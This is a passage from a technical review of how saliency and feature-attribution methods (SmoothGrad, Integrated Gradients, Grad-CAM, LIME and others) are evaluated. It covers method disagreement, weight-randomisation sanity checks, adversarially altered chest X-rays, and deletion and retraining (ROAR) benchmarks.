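| Savings | 0.7 | 2 | −0.6 | 2 |
| Missed payments | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Debt | −0.4 | 4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Account age | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Loan size | −0.1 | 6 | −0.2 | 5 |

With $k=4$, the two top sets share income, savings and debt, so feature agreement is 3/4. Income and savings each have the same rank in both sets, so rank agreement is 2/4. Income and debt each have the same sign in both sets, so sign agreement is also 2/4. Only income matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4. Over all six features, the rank correlation is 0.66 and pairwise rank agreement is 12/15.

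Both methods could be exactly right if these scores come from a linear model. SmoothGrad gives the weights, and Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the applicant's difference from the reference applicant. More savings would help this applicant (0.7), but having less than the reference applicant has lowered their score (−0.6). They have as many missed payments as the reference applicant, so that feature contributed nothing.

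The measures also have different values under chance. If two methods ranked $d$ features at random, feature agreement would average $k/d$, rank agreement $1/d$ and pairwise rank agreement one half. In the loan example, feature agreement would average 0.67 by chance, so 0.75 is only slightly better than chance.

Correlations over all features can also understate agreement. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022), a paper on text classifiers, gives the toy example "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods score the word "great" at 1.00 and 0.80. Both score every other word at 0.06 or less, but they rank those words in opposite orders. Anyone looking at the two maps would say they agree, yet their Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, is −0.43.

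### Which pairs agreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the input gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across four datasets and six kinds of model. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on COMPAS (seven features of criminal defendants) and German Credit (20 features of loan applicants). They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, on news articles, and used a pretrained ResNet-18 for ImageNet photographs. Tree models have no gradients, so for those they could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP.

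| Pair | Data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and input gradient | both tables | strong |
| SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | both tables | weak |
| SmoothGrad and Gradient times Input | both tables | weak |
| Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients | both tables | strong |
| Input gradient and Gradient times Input | both tables | weak |
| Input gradient and Gradient times Input | news | feature agreement 0.61 |
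| SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | photographs, by pixel | rank correlation 0.001 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | photographs, by segment | rank correlation 0.90 |

The results on the two tables fit the theory. SmoothGrad and the gradient, which measure local sensitivity, agree with each other, as do Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, which measure contributions. The two groups also disagreed on the logistic regression, where no method has to approximate anything complicated. So at least some of the disagreement comes from the methods measuring different quantities.

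Averages hide a lot of variation between inputs. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants. Rank agreement also fell as $k$ grew. Chance would give 1/7 at every $k$, so the fall means the methods matched more often on the most important features than on less important ones.

Krishna and colleagues count a disagreement as non-trivial when less than 75% of the features agree or the rank correlation is below 0.5. The 75% threshold is a poor guide on COMPAS, where they compared the top five of seven features. Any two such sets must share at least three features, and random rankings would average 71% agreement. Chance also explains part of the lower rank agreement on German Credit, which has 20 features. Random rankings would average a rank agreement of 0.05 there, compared with 0.14 on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest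 something similar, that more features allow more possible rankings.

The pattern on the tables did not hold for text and images. The gradient and Gradient times Input had disagreed on the tables, but on news articles they shared 61% of their top 11 words, compared with about 25% by chance. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the articles, but chance would give only about 0.02, because a typical text had more than 40 words. On photographs, all pairs of gradient-based methods disagreed strongly, including SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. A comparison of two methods on a seven-column table is therefore weak evidence about how their saliency maps compare.

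Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size explains the contrast on photographs, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments and the gradient methods scored single pixels. This is plausible, but LIME and KernelSHAP may also agree because they both hide segments and record the model's output. Adding up the gradient scores within the same segments would separate the two explanations. A pixel correlation near 0 may also overstate the disagreement. If the ranking used signed scores, two maps could both concentrate on the dog in a photograph and still be uncorrelated, because positive and negative scores alternate among the dog's pixels.

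These comparisons show that a conclusion drawn from one map would often change with another method. If an auditor lists the top three features from SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients may give a different list. The comparisons cannot show which list is right, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, on the flat function from earlier, the gradient and Gradient times Input both give a score of 0 to a feature that raised the output from 0 to 1.

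Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both use the same reference input, the same path from it, the same noise and the same definition of an absent feature. To investigate a disagreement, they first check that both methods explain the same output and score features of the same size. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, gives an example of why the definition of "absent" matters. Even a feature that enters the model linearly can get different scores under different definitions when it depends on other features.

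### How practitioners choose between conflicting maps

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Twelve of these people had also taken part in the interviews. Participants judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. Everyone who saw SmoothGrad beside the plain gradient thought the two agreed to some extent.

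When participants saw a conflict between two explanations, they could choose either one or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of its conflicts with other methods and Gradient times Input in only 7.0%. Nobody chose the gradient over SmoothGrad. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third were that an explanation matched intuition, which tests plausibility, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

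Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements between methods in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way of resolving a conflict, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc rules or are unsure, is based on 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but people clearly can choose a popular method without testing whether it describes the model correctly.

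### Training a model so that the methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, proposed changing the model instead of choosing between methods. While training a network, they rewarded it for accuracy and for agreement between two explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ of each prediction:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1,E_2) + (1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big]$$

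$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $s$ is Spearman's correlation and $p$ is Pearson's, which uses the scores instead of their ranks. Training minimises $L$, and a larger $\lambda$ gives agreement more weight. (The printed formula has a plus sign before the correlations, but minimising that would make the explanations agree less.) Ranks change abruptly when two features swap places, so the method uses a smooth, differentiable approximation of them.

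Researchers trained models on three tabular datasets with six or seven features so that the gradient and Integrated Gradients would agree. On California Housing, with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose for methods not used in the training. Between SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above chance, to 79%.

The starting agreement of 87% is odd because Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along the path, so they may have left out the multiplication by the change in the input. Their version would then measure sensitivity, which would explain the high agreement, and the two papers would be using the name "Integrated Gradients" for different quantities.

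Training for agreement reduced the network's accuracy on California Housing from 84.9% to 83.2%. A linear model reached 81.5%, so the network lost about half of its advantage over the linear model. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on a dataset of electricity prices and by a negligible amount on one of bank marketing. Training for agreement also made the networks more nearly linear, but this cannot fully explain the gain in agreement, because making them more linear with a penalty on large weights hardly improved agreement.

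However, the network may learn to produce matching explanations that have little to do with its predictions. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding as many columns of random numbers as there were real features and counting how often a random column reached an explanation's top five. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1% to 0.1%, and on the electricity data it fell for all six methods. On California Housing it rose for five of the six, most for SHAP, from 8.7% to 20.4%. They conclude that the training does not corrupt the explanations, but the California figures show that this is too strong. The test also detects only credit given to random columns, so it would miss an explanation that ignores them but divides the credit wrongly among the real features.

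Other research on regularisation (changes to training that discourage overly complex models) also distinguishes agreement between methods from faithfulness. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* reports that regularising text classifiers raised agreement and lowered F1, a measure of accuracy, by at most 3 points. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) found that time-series classifiers trained with different kinds of regularisation had similar accuracy but very different faithfulness scores. Someone who regularises a model to make its explanations agree would therefore have to measure faithfulness again. Even if the new model's explanations are faithful, they do not show which explanation of the original model was right.

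### Stability as a property of a model and a method

In a July 2026 position paper, Elangovan and Ting ask whether a claim about a model's explanations still holds when the method changes. For their chest X-ray experiment, whose averages appeared earlier, they kept only the 2,430 images, from five classes, that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. Their stability score is the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in at least one.

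On average, InceptionV3 was the most stable with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. The reversal mostly disappears in the results for each class:

| Class | DenseNet201, LayerCAM | InceptionV3, LayerCAM | DenseNet201, Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
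| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

Pneumonia is the only class for which the leading network differs between Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. InceptionV3 leads by an average of 0.078 with LayerCAM, but its lead would be smaller if Elangovan and Ting had not given rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis makes up 4.2% of the test images but 53% of the weighted average, and without it DenseNet201 would lead with both methods. If every image counts equally, DenseNet201 leads by 0.127 with Grad-CAM++, and InceptionV3 still leads with LayerCAM but by only 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as a negligible effect. They also appear to have trained each network only once, so another run might change the order.

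The sizes of the scores are better evidence for Elangovan and Ting's position. InceptionV3's score on COVID-19 images drops from 0.720 to 0.404 when Grad-CAM++ replaces LayerCAM, so a report based on LayerCAM alone would make the model's explanations look much more stable than one based on Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test such claims with at least two mathematically different methods, and they want makers of medical devices to name the method in regulatory submissions. Both methods in their experiment are relatives of Grad-CAM, so it provides no direct evidence about SmoothGrad.

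Attributions can depend on the model even when the attribution method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared attributions for models with the same predictions across 24 datasets. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, and much less between a tree-based and a linear model. Attributions that disagree may all be faithful, because two models can reach the same prediction from different features.

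## Experiments that alter the model or the input

Two attribution methods can produce similar maps that have little to do with the model. An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using a classifier, and its output can look much like a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for detecting maps that don't depend on the model. Both change what the network has learned, then check whether the map changes too.

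### Randomising the weights and the labels

The first test starts with the map $e$ of a trained network. The tester replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, computes the map again for the same image, and compares it with $e$. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well and repeats the comparison, until no learned weights remain. If $\hat e_l$ is the map after randomising everything from the output down to layer $l$, the result at each stage is a similarity

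$$\rho(e, \hat e_l)$$

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's learned weights and compared its saliency maps from before and after. If a method depends on those weights, the similarity between the maps should fall. For the photograph classifier Inception v3, the procedure had 17 stages. They also tested small networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and got similar results when they randomised one layer at a time. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation ($\rho$), once on absolute scores and once on signed scores. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

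In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels, trains a new network on them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The new network can memorise the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. A method that gives similar maps for both networks cannot be explaining how the images relate to their labels.

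The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially with shuffled labels, as the gradient's did, but the paper does not separately state whether SmoothGrad passed when the weights were randomised.

In these tests, one method's result would have been hard to predict from another's. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only in discarding negative signals at each ReLU, yet it got the opposite result. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, failed even though Grad-CAM passed.

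For Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. With absolute scores, the maps stayed similar to the originals through many stages of randomisation, but with signed scores the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. The input alone can produce a high absolute correlation. Suppose that a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are ink and the rest are exactly 0. If we multiply the picture by two unrelated sets of random gradients, the two resulting maps have a signed rank correlation of about 0, but their absolute rank correlation is about 0.98 because every background pixel scores 0 in both maps.

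Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. When similarity was measured with SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

### Objections to the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation test. The same methods clearly beat the gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured the drop in the output. Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to two features of the randomisation test.

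One is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps the covariance is about 0, so the factor is close to 0 and the method gets an almost perfect score. A program that ignored the model and printed fresh random numbers each time would come out on top. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves measured an SSIM of 0.0002 between two random maps, as a check on the scale. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so the gradient's good result may partly reflect its static.

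The order of randomisation also affects the result. Starting at the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the whole network does not respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map should then give that pixel a score near 0 both before and after randomisation, which keeps the two maps similar. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16 network and found that LRP still highlighted objects such as a golf ball and flagstick, but not the lake or the grass.

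Strong activations in $\phi$ also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two groups with the same number of signals, and every signal in the first group is five times as strong as every signal in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes at least as much is about 6%.

Randomising a layer barely changes the output of some networks. A ResNet, for example, has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the old ones. The LRP map also stayed almost the same, as a faithful map should when the output changes so little.

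These arguments explain why similarity should stay above 0 while the lower layers are intact, but not why guided backpropagation's maps changed little when every layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) proposes an explanation that covers both cases. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does, and the two networks' maps will then look alike even if the method works perfectly. ImageNet photographs usually show one centred object, so they may have the same problem.

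Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye and does not establish how reliably the method responds on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld also suspect that requiring a method to distinguish the two networks on such tasks is too weak a test to separate the existing methods.

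The result of a test can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of guided backpropagation to several object detectors, which are networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. In the paper's examples, the method fails the randomisation test on one detector, but the paper does not fault it on the others.

### Repaired tests and revised verdicts

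Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements. The smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before the comparison, to remove noise. It also randomises from the bottom layer up. In this version, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse and guided backpropagation's score hardly changed, which is consistent with the objection about noise. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

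The efficient version compares just two maps, $e$ from the trained network and $\hat e$ from a fully random one:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which measures how widely the scores spread over different values. A random network should produce a more disordered map, so a higher result counts as better. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. This test also has a flaw, because a histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moved every highlight from the dog to the background without changing the values, the result would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map.

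Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, meaning whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 16 combinations of network, data and methods, the efficient test scores 0.65, the smooth test 0.62 and the original 0.61, so the repairs improve reliability slightly. In some settings, though, the efficient test ranked SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP slightly below a map of random numbers.

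The maps from all ten methods in that study changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten methods pass if the test only checks whether the map depends on the weights. Binder and colleagues think the test should be used only to answer this yes-or-no question. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) also tested SmoothGrad, using X-rays of arms and hands, in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations of Automated AI Musculoskeletal Diagnoses*. SmoothGrad and four other methods passed a test of sensitivity to the weights, but no method met all four of the study's criteria for trustworthiness.

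| Method | Verdict in 2018 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | pass | passes, but ranks below guided backpropagation in the efficient test |
| SmoothGrad | changes with shuffled labels | passes on bone X-rays |
| Grad-CAM | pass | passes on bone X-rays |
| Integrated Gradients | depends on the sign | passes on bone X-rays |
| Gradient times Input | depends on the sign | passes the yes-or-no test |
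| Guided backpropagation | fail | passes the yes-or-no test and Yona and Greenfeld's tasks |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | not among Hedström and colleagues' ten methods |

The clearest reversal is for guided backpropagation. Binder and colleagues credit a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly with showing that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs of its attributions are kept.

Researchers kept using the original test after these criticisms. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which introduces a new attribution method, runs it from the top down and describes it as a test of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also randomises from the top down and uses absolute rank correlation. It concludes from the low similarity that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

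Passing this test shows that a method's maps depend on the model's weights, but not that they are faithful. For any method that passes, we can build another that moves each score to a different pixel, using the same fixed shuffle for every map. The new method highlights the wrong pixels, but it also passes, because applying the same shuffle to two maps doesn't change their rank correlation.

A failed test can be more informative, but only if the tester knows that the two networks rely on different pixels, which is why Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks are useful. If a method then gives both networks the same map, that map cannot be faithful to both. But if the randomised network still relies on many of the same pixels, a similar map may be correct.

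### Chest X-rays altered against one method and tried on others

A randomisation test examines each method separately. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing transfer directly. The study altered medical images so that the map no longer matched the prediction under one method, then checked whether the same images caused this mismatch under six others. It covered 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain scans, and used two convolutional networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, for the chest X-rays.

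The alterations were slight, spread over the image and tuned to the network. Some tested the map's sensitivity by changing the prediction while leaving the map nearly the same. Others tested its robustness by changing the map while leaving the prediction nearly the same. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and picked out the altered image less than 44.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is a prediction-saliency correlation. They measured how much the prediction and the saliency map changed for each altered image, then computed Pearson's correlation between the two changes. A value of 1 would mean that the two increase together in a perfectly linear relationship. On the chest X-rays, the highest value for any method was 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness.

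The study's preprint reports these results by method and network. In the table below, "own" means the alterations targeted the method in that row, and "transferred" means the images were altered to fool Integrated Gradients. The transferred values are averages over five diseases.

| Method | ResNet-152, own | ResNet-152, transferred | DenseNet-121, own | DenseNet-121, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
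| Input gradient | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.04 | – | 0.25 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| XRAI (scores regions using Integrated Gradients) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Integrated Gradients ranks last on ResNet-152 but ties for third on DenseNet-121, where SmoothGrad falls to last. The rank correlation between the two "own" columns is about −0.13, so the ranking on one network did not predict the ranking on the other. However, many of the differences are too small to be meaningful. The published 95% interval for the highest sensitivity value runs from 0.12 to 0.38. The preprint also repeats the same "own" values for all five diseases, so each method has only one such measurement per network.

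A low correlation shows that someone can deliberately make the map and the prediction change independently, but not that the map was unfaithful. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every image, so a gradient map should stay the same however much the prediction changes. A map of each pixel's contribution can also look almost unchanged. If an alteration lowers the contribution of each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 grey image by 0.0002, the output falls by about 10. A map that looks normal is still a problem for a radiologist, because it gives no warning that the prediction has changed. Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a commercial prototype, measured by the area under the ROC curve, by 8.6% without affecting the map, even though they could not see the prototype's internals.

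The preprint describes the lack of sensitivity as transferable across methods. The networks' predictions on the transferred images collapsed for all seven methods, but this was inevitable because the images and networks were the same, so the evidence for transfer comes from the maps. Most maps stayed fairly similar to the originals, with an SSIM between 0.70 and 0.88, though Grad-CAM's averaged only 0.60 on DenseNet-121. The weakness carried over, but often in a milder form. For example, SmoothGrad's correlation on DenseNet-121 was 0.02 when the alterations targeted SmoothGrad and 0.25 when they targeted Integrated Gradients.

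The robustness results differ more between methods. Here the alterations pushed the Integrated Gradients map towards a false target chosen in advance, and the map reached an SSIM of 0.93 with that target on both networks. On the same images, the plain gradient's map reached 0.89 on ResNet-152 and 0.90 on DenseNet-121, but SmoothGrad's reached only 0.27 and 0.34. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, which may have weakened an alteration tuned to a different calculation. Alterations tuned to SmoothGrad itself still brought its map to between 0.77 and 0.93. Here too, the preprint gives one set of transfer figures for all five diseases, so this contrast needs to be replicated. If it holds, images altered to mislead Integrated Gradients are a fair test of the plain gradient but would make SmoothGrad look much more robust than it is.

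## Experiments that remove the features a map marks as important

If a saliency map is faithful, removing the pixels with the highest scores should change the model's output more than removing other pixels. Researchers have built several tests on this idea. The tester must choose what replaces the removed pixels and whether to retrain the model afterwards, and either choice can change which attribution method scores best.

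### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, the tester sorts the features by score and replaces the highest-scoring few percent with a replacement value, such as black. The tester then runs the model, records the output, replaces the next few percent, and continues until nothing of the original input remains. If $y_k$ is the output after $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the area under the resulting curve is

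$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{y_{k-1}+y_k}{2}$$

A small area is good because it means the output fell early. The insertion test instead starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-scoring features first, so a large area is good.

The function $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(2x_1,1)+0.3x_2$ from the section on theory makes the role of the replacement value easy to see. Its output at $(1,1)$ is 1.3.

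| Replacement value | Removed first | Outputs | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.475 |
| 0 | $x_2$ | 1.3, 1.0, 0 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | $x_1$ | 1.3, 1.3, 1.15 | 1.263 |
| 0.5 | $x_2$ | 1.3, 1.15, 1.15 | 1.188 |

Replacing $x_1$ by 0 lowers the output by 1.0, and replacing $x_2$ by 0 lowers it by 0.3. Methods that rank $x_1$ first, such as Integrated Gradients with reference $(0,0)$, therefore score better. If the replacement value is 0.5, the drops are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.15 for $x_2$, so methods that rank $x_2$ first, such as the input gradient, score better. The model and the maps are the same in both cases. Changing the replacement value also reverses which methods score better on the insertion test.

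On a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-c)$, which is the Integrated Gradients score with reference $c$. If a test uses the same value for both the replacement and the reference, no method can score higher than Integrated Gradients. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, with zero as the replacement value, the best possible methods on a linear model are Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (a method that hides random parts of the image).

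They also state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal if the tester adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. As printed, this statement seems to have a sign error. Adding noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average, so disturbing the features with the largest weights first gives the largest area, when the optimal order should give the smallest. The result holds if the tester subtracts the noise. It also fits the experiment by Han and colleagues described earlier, in which the contribution methods did better with zeros and the gradient and SmoothGrad did better with noise.

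Picard and colleagues ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 and repeated the deletion test with 11 replacement values. These included noise, single values such as the mean, shuffled or averaged pixel neighbourhoods, and images that kept only some of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed a lot with the replacement value, for a vision transformer as well as for the ResNet-50.

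The insertion ranking was much more stable, but for a bad reason. For each altered image, Picard and colleagues measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything the network has seen, so it favors whichever map makes the image resemble the training data soonest. If that happens with every replacement value, the rankings can agree with each other even if they are wrong.

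A good replacement value would remove information while keeping the image close to the training data, and none of the existing ones did both well. Filling the gap with realistic content can leave the evidence in place. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow and an image generator paints in more snow, the classifier can still use it. They instead optimise an image for each network so that the features entering its last layer are all close to zero. This balanced the two goals better, but it does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

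### Retraining the model after removal

A drop in the deletion test may mean that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the network has never seen an image like the altered one. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to try to separate these explanations. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels held little that it needed.

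When 90% of pixels were removed at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained only on intact ImageNet photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 retrained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first model was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), training five networks for each condition. They compared the methods with random scores and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in percent. Lower is better, because it means the removed features were more important. On intact images, accuracy was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food-101.

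| Pixels removed by | Birdsnap, 10% removed | Birdsnap, 50% | Birdsnap, 90% | Food-101, 10% | Food-101, 50% | Food-101, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 60.1 | 51.1 | 38.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Input gradient | 62.1 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 42.9 | 33.0 | 12.4 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 41.7 | 33.2 | 9.2 | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

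Plain SmoothGrad did worse than random scores and worse than the single gradient it is meant to improve. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than random scores. All three use the same gradients from the same kind of noisy copies. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, squared SmoothGrad averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. For any set of gradients $G_i$ of feature $i$,

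$$\text{mean of } G_i^2 = (\text{mean of } G_i)^2 + \text{variance of } G_i$$

so squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad nearly coincide when the average gradient is small compared with its spread, which Hooker and colleagues found for many images. The earlier pixel whose gradient flips between $+1$ and $-1$ gets 0 from SmoothGrad but 1 from the other two. A pixel with a gradient of 0.1 in every copy gets 0.1 from SmoothGrad, 0.01 from squared SmoothGrad and 0 from VarGrad, so SmoothGrad puts the two pixels in the opposite order.

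A ROAR result for SmoothGrad therefore gives almost no information about squared SmoothGrad, despite the shared name. The open-source SmoothGrad code uses the squared version by default, although the original paper does not describe it, so a reader may need to check a study's code to find out which version it used.

The benefit of averaging squares or taking the variance carried over to Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation on all three datasets. The gradient was the best underlying method on ImageNet and Food-101, and guided backpropagation was the best on Birdsnap. The poor result for plain SmoothGrad was less general than the paper's summary suggests, because SmoothGrad applied to guided backpropagation beat random scores on Birdsnap and Food-101 when 10% or 30% of the pixels were removed.

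SmoothGrad did badly partly because its scores are signed. Removing the 90% of pixels with the highest signed scores leaves those with the most negative scores, which may well lie on the object too. Squaring a single gradient map, without any averaging, brought it slightly ahead of random scores but still far behind squared SmoothGrad, so the signs are only part of the explanation.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. If two regions of an image carry the same information and the original network uses only the first, a faithful map highlights the first. But a network retrained without that region can learn to use the second and stay just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall when features are redundant, and they treat a fall as much better evidence than no fall. SmoothGrad's result is therefore a reason to doubt its maps, but not proof that they misdescribe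 the original network.

### The shape of the removed region

When a tester paints the removed pixels grey, the new network can still use their location to classify the image. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads the tester to grey out the object, and the new network can learn that grey on the left means "left". Its accuracy then stays high, so a good method gets a bad score.

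Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak using mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone, and the third is the information the mask would still add for someone who already has the altered image. If every removed pixel has the same grey value, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and does not cancel the second.

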